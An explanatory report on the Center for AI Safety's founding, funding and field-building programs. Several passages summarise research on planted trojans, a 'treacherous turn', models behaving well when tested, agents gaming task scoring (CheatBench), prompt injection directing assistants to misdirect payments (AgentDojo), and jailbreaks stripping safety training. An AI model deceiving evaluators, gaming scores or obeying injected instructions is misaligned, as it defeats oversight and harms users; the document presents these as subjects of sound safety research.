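# The Center for AI Safety: its founding by Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, and its programs to build the field of AI safety research

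## Why CAIS was founded, and who paid for it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce the risks artificial intelligence poses to society. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang and still directs it. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of professors. CAIS's efforts to get more people working on AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control) began earlier and drew less attention. It has taught courses, run competitions, lent out computing power and paid philosophers to work on the subject.

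Hendrycks earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 2022, the year CAIS began. By then many people in machine learning were using Hendrycks's work, whether or not they cared about safety. Hendrycks was the lead author of the 2016 paper that introduced GELU, a mathematical function that sets how strongly each unit of a neural network responds to its input. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, followed in 2020, and AI companies reported their scores on it for years when they released new models. Hendrycks's safety research was mostly about robustness and detecting inputs unlike anything a model saw in training. Hendrycks has cited *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, as one of the influences that led to this work.

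CAIS gave April 2022 as its date of formation in its first year's tax return, a public Form 990 that Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* reproduces. Hendrycks was president, working 40 hours a week for $119,465. Zhang, the treasurer, and Rune Kvist, a third director, each worked five hours a week without pay. CAIS had five employees at the end of 2022.

### The reasoning behind the organization

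The plan is older than the nonprofit. In September 2021, Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a roadmap for safety research within machine learning (ML). *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the Center for AI Safety's catalogue of its papers, summarizes the roadmap's four problems as withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering ML systems, and reducing deployment hazards.

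Robustness means withstanding hazards, so that a system keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions. For example, a car's camera software should still recognize a stop sign that somebody has covered with stickers. Monitoring means identifying hazards, which includes checking a finished model for a trojan, a hidden behavior that someone planted during training and that a particular input triggers. Alignment, or steering, means giving a system the aims its makers intend. A video recommender scored on holding viewers' attention will learn to do so regardless of how that affects them, so an alignment researcher would look for a better measure. Systemic safety, the last of the four, deals with the setting in which people use a model. For example, weak computer security might let a thief copy a powerful model, and machine learning could help defenders find the holes first.

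Listing alignment as only one of four areas was a choice. Many people worried about advanced AI used "alignment" and "safety" almost interchangeably, and their discussions were often about hypothetical future systems. Robustness already had a large academic literature, so under the 2021 division, a researcher with no opinion about superintelligence could find a safety problem close to work that colleagues were already doing.

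*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published on internet forums in 2022, argued for recruiting existing machine-learning researchers, who far outnumbered the people then working on AI risk. These researchers publish at a few big conferences, and they tend to take up a problem once someone has defined it sharply enough to measure progress, usually with a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems). On this view, the way to recruit them is to supply well-posed problems, along with the tests, prizes and equipment for working on them, rather than to win a philosophical argument first.

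One worry about this approach is that a large research community will adopt the problems it can measure, while some of the hazards that matter most for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) are hard to measure. For example, a system that behaves well because it can tell that someone is testing it will pass the benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside's approach doesn't remove this difficulty, but it does bring in more people to work on it. The range of problems that can be measured has also grown somewhat since then. In September 2026, CAIS researchers released CheatBench, a benchmark for how often AI agents game the scoring of their tasks.

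CAIS also won't take on research that improves safety only by improving a model's general capability. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of nearly every kind, including on tests labeled as safety tests, so a lab could report steady "safety" progress while only building stronger systems, which are the source of the danger. CAIS therefore requires a project to improve safety relative to capability. This rule is hard to apply to some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes the model both easier to control and more useful. Reasonable people will disagree about which effect is larger. But the rule does exclude the simplest case, in which someone trains a bigger model and calls its lower error rate a safety result.

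In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, the Center for AI Safety divides its mission into safety research, building the field of safety researchers, and advocacy for safety standards. The research has included essays on strategy and technical papers such as CheatBench. The advocacy includes the 2023 statement. A separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

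Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill and resources of the people researching a subject. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* lists computing power, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions as ways to do this. Field-building can involve research, such as creating a new benchmark for a competition, but its goal is to help other people find things out that they otherwise would not have. Whether it has succeeded is much harder to check than whether a research project has found something out.

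### Open Philanthropy's grants

The largest funder on record in CAIS's first two years was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Four of the recommended grants went to CAIS within about a year.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
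|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an exit grant |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

The first and largest grant appears in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022). Nearly three quarters of the total came before the exit grant as general support, which CAIS could spend as it saw fit. Only the February 2023 grant was for particular projects, and Open Philanthropy described it as support for philosophers researching AI safety and for machine learning events. The April 2023 grant, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) also records, was again for general support.

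Open Philanthropy called its October 2023 award an exit grant, meaning a last grant that gives an organization time to find other funders. It expected the money to provide "approximately one year of operational support" and gave no reason for ending its support. The award equaled about a quarter of CAIS's operating budget for 2024. To stay near that size, CAIS would soon need several million dollars a year from other funders.

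No later Open Philanthropy grant to CAIS has come to light, but the available records don't rule one out. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists Good Ventures among the foundations that made grants to CAIS in 2025, without giving an amount. This could be new money or an earlier payment listed under a later year, because such databases often use the year of a tax filing rather than the year of an award. For example, Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a similar profile, lists the November 2022 grant under 2023.

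### The FTX money

Another early source of money was FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt in November 2022. When a company fails, the people managing its remaining assets for its creditors can investigate payments it made beforehand and sometimes sue to get them back, even from charities (a "clawback").

On October 25, 2023, FTX asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS during 2022, according to the motion, and it wanted information about those payments and any contracts behind them. It did not demand repayment, although a bankruptcy estate that investigates past transfers is normally deciding whether to do so.

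CAIS reported $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022, only $158,500 more than the FTX transfers. Intellispect's copy of the tax return does not identify the donors. The return cannot include both the FTX money and the whole Open Philanthropy grant of November 2022, which together come to $11.66 million. The published figures don't settle which year CAIS booked the grant. If it was 2023, as Grantable's dating suggests, FTX may have supplied almost all of CAIS's first-year income. If it was 2022, most of the FTX money must appear elsewhere, perhaps in the accounts of another body that held funds for the project before CAIS had its own.

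CAIS had spent little of its income by the end of 2022. Its expenses for the year were $816,760, and it closed the year with $5.9 million in cash. Donors had restricted how or when CAIS could use nearly all of its net assets, $5,841,740.

No account has surfaced of how the FTX inquiry ended, including whether the court granted the subpoena or CAIS returned anything. A new lawsuit now looks unlikely. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the deadline for the estate to bring new recovery suits has passed, and a letter demanding money would not have extended it. The post concerns recipients of FTX money in general and is explicitly not legal advice. CAIS and the estate could also have settled privately before the deadline.

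### Funding since 2024

CAIS found other money. According to Impala, it had revenue of $10.2 million in 2024 against an operating budget of about $7.2 million, and no single funder supplied half of the revenue. The revenue figure and the claim about funders come from a summary that Impala generated with ChatGPT, so they are a little less reliable than the budget figure. By these figures, CAIS was spending almost nine times what it had spent in 2022 and taking in about $3 million more than it spent.

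Where the $10.2 million came from is only partly visible. Grantable collects the grants that other organizations reported giving to CAIS in their own tax filings, and those it dates to 2024 add up to about $2.3 million:

- Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $1,050,540.
- Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward, a share of a grant that Georgetown had itself received.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company that makes ChatGPT, gave $333,333 for safety research.
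- Vanguard Charitable gave $216,000.
- Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for a project on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.
- Three smaller donors gave $151,000 between them.

That leaves more than three quarters of the year's revenue without a named source. The list is certainly incomplete. It has no 2024 grant above $1.1 million, whereas Impala reports that the largest was more than $1.9 million, and it omits two of the four Open Philanthropy awards. Even a complete list wouldn't identify the wealthy people who direct gifts from accounts at Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, because the filings show only the organization that manages the account. Outsiders could easily see that CAIS depended on Open Philanthropy, but they can't tell whether it now depends on another single donor giving through several of these accounts.

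The OpenAI Foundation's gift was only about 3 percent of the year's revenue, but it means CAIS has taken money from a body connected to one of the companies whose products it studies. Hendrycks has similar ties, as safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI and, from November 2024, as an adviser to the data company Scale AI. Both posts came with a salary of one dollar, and he holds no shares in xAI.

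Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on existential risk, is one of the few recent funders whose reasoning is partly public. In 2025 twelve evaluators advised him on a round of grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer program converted the estimates into dollar amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $289,000 for CAIS, under 1 percent of the $34.33 million round. CAIS had already won a "speculation grant" of $433,911, an advance that the fund awards before the evaluators finish. The advance was about $145,000 more than the evaluators eventually recommended. They recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which keeps separate accounts.

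Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, works closely with CAIS but, on the available evidence, does not fund it. It offers computing power from CAIS to researchers whose AI safety projects it pays for, and CAIS now accepts new outside applications only from those researchers, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. Eric Schmidt also wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Schmidt Sciences may well cover the cost of the computing its grantees use. The filings that Grantable gathered show no grant from it to CAIS, but this is weak evidence that it gave none, because so much of CAIS's 2024 revenue is unattributed.

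## Courses, newsletters and competitions, from 2021

### A paid summer for undergraduates

In the summer of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, also financed CAIS's first course, Machine Learning Safety Scholars (MLSS). The online program paid undergraduates to learn enough machine learning to start on safety research. Much of the teaching material came from public online lectures by MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University, and Hendrycks was recording a set on safety. CAIS added a stipend, deadlines and teaching assistants.

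More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, according to a report by Woodside, who managed the program. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. They spent two weeks on basic machine learning, three on deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI) and three on safety. The project was supposed to fill a ninth week but ran into a tenth. Students also wrote programs and read published papers, naming a strength and a weakness of each paper. They liked the papers best, and several said they no longer found research intimidating.

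Sixty-three students (about 60 percent) graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside collected the dropouts' reasons, which could overlap. Thirteen had personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend the time on other things, eight found the work harder or longer than they expected, and eight had plagiarized. The application form had asked whether applicants were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many who ticked "yes" had assumed the figure was exaggerated. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times men's, though this estimate is rough (80 percent confidence interval: 2.6 to 12). Woodside took it seriously and regretted not following up more with students who fell behind, especially women.

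The plagiarism was a surprise. Woodside suspected 19 students of it, and at least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment and collect the stipend. CAIS expelled those two without paying them.

All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, because CAIS withheld the last of the stipend until they confirmed they had. Forty-four said MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it less important. Most would not have taken part without the stipend, though only five gave money as their main reason. The survey did not cover the 41 people who quit, who presumably liked the program less. The reading list may also have biased the graduates' views, since Woodside later thought it should have included more arguments against AI risk.

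Nine in ten graduates already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety. This is roughly what one would expect, since CAIS advertised the program mainly on the movement's forums and through its student groups. MLSS therefore did little of the recruiting that Hendrycks and Woodside had argued for that same year, and mostly taught skills to people who were already interested.

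The deep learning weeks also went too fast and the basic weeks were less useful, so students fell behind and spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. Woodside recommended replacing the basic material with more time on deep learning. There were too few assistants to lead small discussions, and some students were in online breakout rooms where everyone else had their cameras off.

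### Intro to ML Safety

CAIS then turned the three safety weeks of MLSS into a separate course, Intro to ML Safety, for people who already knew deep learning, instead of repeating the full program. The post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, from August 2022, pointed out that most existing teaching materials assumed readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk. The new course was meant for ordinary machine-learning researchers, so it could not make that assumption.

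The course therefore starts with some background and then teaches how engineers in other industries analyze hazards. Students next work through robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and they reach the arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe only at the end. The last assignment encourages them to judge those arguments. A researcher who found them unconvincing would still have learned how to test a model for trojans. The *Schedule* lists 23 lectures.

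One of the early lectures, on breaking risk into parts, gives the idea that holds the course together. A student's *Summary of ML Safety Course* illustrates it with the flu. The risk that someone falls seriously ill depends on three things, which the lecture multiplies:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is how common and how severe the flu is that winter. Exposure is how often the person meets people who carry it, and vulnerability is whatever makes an infection worse, such as old age. A frail man who stays at home may run no more risk than a healthy nurse on a crowded ward. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the risk, and halving two cuts it to a quarter.

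Hendrycks's areas of ML safety fit into this formula. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety lowers risk more generally. For example, detecting a trojan before a company releases the model reduces exposure to the trojan, even if nobody knows how to remove it.

The formula is less convincing when the factors affect one another. A flu virus doesn't look for people who stay at home, but a capable AI system with the wrong goals might look for gaps in its monitoring, so a larger hazard would also mean more exposure. The next lecture deals with part of this problem. It covers several standard models of how accidents happen, including one that pictures layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, and explains why such models can fail in complex systems, where problems come from how the parts interact.

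Later lectures are closer to laboratory work. In the anomaly detection lecture, students learn to build a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input looks. They test it on a mix of pictures like those a model was trained on and pictures from categories the model has never seen. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. This is the sort of well-defined problem that Hendrycks hoped would attract researchers. However, many of the course's examples come from image classifiers, and it isn't clear how much of what works on photographs also works for a system that writes and acts.

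CAIS ran two online cohorts of the course in 2023, which it said had about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers in total (Center for AI Safety, 2023). The summer cohort required five to ten hours a week for eight weeks and offered eligible students $500 for finishing (*Intro to ML Safety virtual program*). MLSS had required nearly a full working week, so the new course was much easier to combine with a job or a degree. It also cost less per student and gave people less incentive to plagiarize. The lectures and assignments are still free online. CAIS also lists a $2,000 scholarship for students who want to go on to research and have found a mentor.

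### A textbook for everyone else

CAIS's next course was for a different audience. Its textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which Taylor & Francis published in December 2024, requires no background in machine learning. It explains how modern AI works and why it is hard to make safe, drawing on safety engineering, economics and the study of complex systems. Long parts cover people and institutions. One is about collective action problems, in which each company or country does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. For example, a developer that wants to test its model for another six months may release it now because a rival won't wait. Other parts cover safety standards, international treaties, and whether many people or only a few should have access to the most advanced systems.

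The textbook opens with catastrophe, which the earlier course, Intro to ML Safety, leaves until the end. Its first chapter covers malicious use, racing between developers, careless organizations and AI systems that escape control. Timing is probably part of the reason for the change. In 2022 CAIS was trying not to lose researchers who might be put off by talk of extinction. The book came out after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, when CAIS had less reason to be tactful.

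Hendrycks's explanation is that AI safety is a problem for society as well as for machine learning. If competition makes companies cut corners, a better trojan detector won't help much unless somebody requires them to use it, and the people who write such requirements are mostly lawyers, officials and economists. This seems right, but it stretches the idea of field-building. A doctoral student who takes Intro to ML Safety may later write safety papers, while a civil servant who reads the textbook may make better decisions, which could matter more but doesn't increase the number of researchers.

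An online course based on the book had 240 participants in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024), more than twice as many as the two 2023 cohorts of Intro to ML Safety combined. CAIS's home page now advertises the course with the words "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders", which could be a count of past participants or a goal.

The latest version is a free course on Coursera, a large commercial platform for online classes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced it that October in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It shortens and updates the textbook into three modules, on what AI can do and what drives its progress, on the major risks, and on governance. None covers how to do safety research. Coursera could bring CAIS far more students than it has ever had, but enrollment there will be hard to compare with the earlier numbers. Signing up for a free course takes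 a minute and usually only a small share of students finish, while the 63 graduates of MLSS spent most of a summer on the program.

### Two newsletters

CAIS publishes two newsletters with confusingly similar names. Hendrycks started the older one, the ML Safety Newsletter, in October 2021, before CAIS existed. It is for researchers, and a typical early issue sorted new papers under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, described each in a paragraph, and linked to the paper and often to its code. A robustness researcher could use it to keep up with work scattered across several conferences. The *CAIS Field Building* page still offers it and lists it as monthly, although in its first year issues usually came out two or three months apart.

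The AI Safety Newsletter began in April 2023 and is advertised as requiring no technical background. It comes out about every two weeks and had reached issue 86 by November 24, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) archive. Recent issues have covered the US midterm elections, talks between the United States and China, cyberattacks and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The newsletter also covers research, including CAIS's own. An issue on September 29 discussed CheatBench, which CAIS had released the day before.

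The general newsletter has grown much faster than any of the courses. At the end of 2023 the two newsletters had a little over 7,500 subscribers between them. By the end of 2024 the general one alone had more than 24,000, three times as many as at the start of that year. CAIS has therefore found an audience for news about AI safety, but subscriber counts don't measure how many readers do research or might do it. The smaller technical newsletter may well be more useful for building the research field, since nearly everyone who wants summaries of new robustness papers is able to write such papers.

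### Hunting for trojans

Competitions tested Hendrycks's plan for attracting researchers most directly. CAIS's best-known contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly machine-learning conferences. It was about how hard it is to find a hidden behavior when whoever planted it has tried to conceal it.

Entrants could defend or attack. Defenders received a collection of neural networks and had to identify which ones contained trojans. In a harder version, they had to work out what a trojan did and what kind of input triggered it. Attackers made their own trojaned networks, which the organizers scored by how well they evaded a standard detector. Including attackers made the contest a better test, because a detector that catches only crude trojans looks excellent if it is never tested on carefully made ones.

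The second challenge, in 2023, used large language models instead of small networks. The organizers planted many trojans in a model and told entrants what text each one produced, and entrants had to find the input that triggered it. CAIS also added a red-teaming track, in which entrants attacked a model by looking for inputs that would make it do things its developers had trained it to refuse. More than 125 teams took part and sent in over 3,400 submissions, or about 27 per team.

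Deliberately planted trojans are a real security problem, but CAIS cared about them mainly because it hoped that the methods for finding them would also help to detect a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Ordinary testing would miss both. However, the organizers of a contest know exactly which trojans they planted and can therefore score the answers. If a model developed a hidden aim in training, nobody would have a list to check answers against, and the aim might not depend on a neat trigger. A good result in the challenge is therefore encouraging for detecting planted trojans, but only weak evidence that the same methods would detect a treacherous turn.

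### Prizes for writing about existential risk

CAIS also organized a workshop on ML safety at NeurIPS in 2022, with $100,000 in prizes. Half of the money was for papers that were good by the usual standards, and half was for papers that included an analysis of how the work related to existential risk.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide by Hendrycks and the CAIS researcher Mantas Mazeika, explained what such an analysis should contain. They complained that much safety research was motivated by existential risk but did not discuss risk carefully, and they supplied a questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", for authors to fill in. Authors first explain how their work would reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it would affect, and in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They then describe weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong assumptions,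 or a method that competing companies would be tempted to drop because it makes their products worse. Finally, they assess whether the work improves safety more than it improves general AI capabilities, and how it might bring the dangers closer.

In a paper on trojan detection, the first part would be easy to write. It could describe a powerful system that passes every test and then acts against its operators, and explain that a detector might have caught it. The second part would be more uncomfortable to write, because it would have to admit that the detector had only been used on trojans that researchers had planted.

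The argument for paying people to write this analysis is that most of them would otherwise never try. Conference papers have strict page limits, reviewers at the time gave little credit for speculation about extinction, and a young researcher might reasonably have worried about looking eccentric. A prize at a NeurIPS workshop gave researchers an acceptable reason to try. Writing the analysis might also change the research, if an author noticed that the method would fail in the situation that was supposed to justify it.

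On the other hand, the prizes may have led researchers to write about existential risk without making them more interested in it. Someone with a finished paper on image recognition could add a page connecting it to existential risk, compete for a share of $50,000, and never think about the subject again. Scientists are used to writing this way, as grant applications in basic biology routinely mention cancer. The questions about weaknesses make it harder to feign interest, but a clever author can answer those insincerely too, and judges see only the written answers.

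MLSS offers some evidence, because CAIS also paid its participants to engage with AI safety, and few of them said they had come for the money. But nearly all of its graduates had been interested beforehand, and the workshop prizes were meant for people who weren't. A better test would be whether the authors kept writing about existential risk without being paid. Until someone checks, the safest conclusion is that the prizes made the subject easier to mention at a mainstream conference. Since readers couldn't tell whether the authors were sincere, that has some value even if many were not.

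CAIS's later conference events relied less on prizes. In 2023 it helped organize evening socials on ML safety at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and about 300 researchers came to each. Socials at two conferences in 2024 drew an estimated 200 or more. At NeurIPS in December 2024, CAIS ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents that accepted 34 of 51 submitted papers. These events were small compared with NeurIPS as a whole, which draws well over ten thousand people, but they let students meet more safety researchers in an evening than most universities employ.

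### SafeBench

In 2024, CAIS launched SafeBench, its largest competition, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new safety benchmarks. Each entry had to measure something in robustness, monitoring, alignment or "safety applications". The last category, which was close to the older idea of systemic safety, covered uses of AI that make the world safer. By the end of the year, 120 researchers had registered.

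A prize like this can easily reward a benchmark that measures general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing*, a paper CAIS researchers published the same year, found that scores on many supposed safety benchmarks correlate with a model's general capability.

CAIS announced the three top prizes in 2025, and two went to benchmarks that deal with this problem in different ways. AgentDojo tests AI assistants that handle things like email and bank payments. Some of the material they read contains an attacker's instructions, such as a line in a message telling the assistant to send money elsewhere. The benchmark records how often the attack works and how often the assistant completes its real task, so an assistant can't score well by refusing to do anything.

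Cybench measures how many of 40 problems from hacking contests for people an AI agent can solve. Scores rise with general capability, but a high score is a warning, so a company couldn't present it as progress on safety. Anthropic has reported Cybench results when assessing how dangerous its new models might be.

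## Free computing power and a fellowship for philosophers, from 2023

Building a benchmark or looking for trojans in a large model requires running the model many times, and many researchers don't have the computing power to do this. In February 2023 CAIS began lending computing power for free to people working on AI safety. That year it also paid a group of philosophers, who mostly needed time, to work on AI safety.

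### The shortage of GPUs

The scarce part is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, but they are also very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. A model runs slowly or not at all unless its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fit in the GPU card's own memory.

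A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), so two cards with 80 GB each are needed just to hold it. Training takes far more memory. A common method also stores a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. The model would then need 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 cards before any training data was loaded.

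The typical academic who answered a survey in April 2024 could use four GPUs for days at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Four 80 GB cards could hold the model in the example but not train it by that method, and four 24 GB gaming cards couldn't hold it at all. Few respondents could rent more, since 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). These figures are rough because the organizers found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels.

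Universities also have larger shared machines, typically with a few hundred GPUs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes significant delays for users of these machines. According to the report, clusters at companies such as Google and Meta have anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs.

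### What CAIS lent, and to whom

CAIS's cluster was about as large as a good university's, but only safety researchers could use it. The form for outside researchers, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, listed 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and links between machines that ran at 1,600 gigabits a second. Fast links matter because GPUs that share a model have to pass numbers to each other constantly.

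A set of 256 cards running all day for a year provides about 2.24 million card-hours. CAIS appears to rent its cards, since it advertised in 2025 for a *DevOps Engineer* to work with its cloud provider and produce billing reports. The rate it pays doesn't appear to be public. At an illustrative rate of one dollar per card-hour, the cards would cost $2.24 million a year, nearly a third of CAIS's operating budget for 2024. At two dollars, they would cost almost two thirds of it.

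Anyone working on ML safety could apply, but according to the form, limited capacity made the program "primarily for professors". This was a sensible way to ration the cards, because a professor usually has several students who can use them and some experience of running large experiments. It also sent much of the help to well-equipped universities. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 16 collaborators, all professors, at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. The rule wasn't strict, though, since Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, was an author of two of the papers that CAIS lists.

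Most of those papers clearly belong to ML safety. In one of the best known, Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to automatically generate text that made GPT-4 and other models ignore their safety training when it was added to a request. Another paper tested a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. David Wagner's group at Berkeley worked on detecting Android malware, which fits under systemic safety.

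Some of the other papers are harder to reconcile with CAIS's rule against work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. *SPFormer* is about improving a standard design for image recognition, and *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* is about getting a language model to produce more useful numerical summaries of text. Perhaps researchers whom CAIS had admitted for a safety project also used the cards for other work. This would be hard to prevent without checking every job, and CAIS may have thought it a minor problem worth tolerating to keep good researchers on the cluster.

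By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). A year later, the totals were about 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had been cited more than 4,000 times, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024).

There are no reliable figures after that. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety still advertised about 100 papers, more than 150 active users and more than 2,500 citations. A running total of papers shouldn't fall, so CAIS probably wrote these numbers before the end of 2024 and never updated them.

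If all 256 cards ran throughout 2024, they provided about 29,000 card-hours for each of that year's 77 papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects in its survey lasted about five months on average, and an academic who ran four cards nonstop for that long would get about 15,000 card-hours. The cluster's figure is only about twice that, and CAIS's own staff used some of the hours. The main benefit may have been that a researcher could use dozens of cards at once for a short time.

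### The Reversal Curse

*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues, is one of the best-known papers from the cluster. It tested whether a language model that learns a fact in one direction can also use it in the other. A person who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can then answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?"

The researchers invented facts that no model could have seen before. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 further on sentences stating, for example, that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, always with the name first. When asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed, and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

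In a second experiment, which used real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time when given the parent's name. Presumably this is because people write about Tom Cruise's mother mainly in texts about Tom Cruise. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but they hadn't learned the reversed fact from training.

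*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B" can be misleading here. Swapping the two names may produce a false statement, so the fair test is whether a model can use the proper inverse of the relation. If Alice's husband is Bob, the inverse is that Bob's wife is Alice.

The connection to safety is less obvious than with trojans. Evans's group was also studying whether a model could read about a test during training and later use that information to pass it, without seeing any examples. A model that did this well might behave better whenever it recognized an evaluation. The reversal curse suggested that models were worse at using what they had learned in training than their fluent answers implied, which is mildly reassuring.

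In later controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced reversal failures to word order rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations. The failures nearly disappeared when the training data included both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in another way and raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50 percent.

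However, these fixes may not lead a model to store a fact as a single entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions through a different kind of training, and found signs that the models stored the two directions separately.

It isn't clear how much CAIS helped with *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 run only on computers that OpenAI controls, so CAIS's GPUs could have helped only with the Llama-1 experiments. Those experiments still mattered, because they showed that the problem wasn't limited to one company's models.

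### Whether researchers needed the cluster

In a 2023 user survey, 70 percent of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30 percent said it sped up their work significantly. The Center for AI Safety didn't say how many labs responded.

The respondents also had good reason to be positive, because they were getting free computing power from an organization that would decide whether they kept getting it. The two published answers, which together cover every respondent, are both favorable. Even an honest lab would have had to guess what it would have done without the free computing power. "Not possible in its current scope" could mean that there would have been no project at all, or the same project with a smaller model.

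Some of the supported work was quite cheap. *BadLlama* showed that someone with a few hundred dollars could make one of Meta's models refuse less than 1 percent of harmful requests. Most professors could find that much money, but a student working alone might not, and failed attempts add to the cost.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that more GPUs lead to much better papers. It examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing and found that the GPU resources authors reported explained little of the difference in citations. But many authors didn't report their GPU resources, and the comparison can't show what a particular lab would have done with more GPUs. I'd guess the cluster mattered most for work that had to train large models or attack them thousands of times, and much less for other work.

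### How access narrowed

By 2025, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they were Schmidt Sciences grantees. These grantees included the researchers on 27 projects that the philanthropy announced that February in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). One of them, Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois, was to test how well AI agents could carry out complex cyberattacks, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*.

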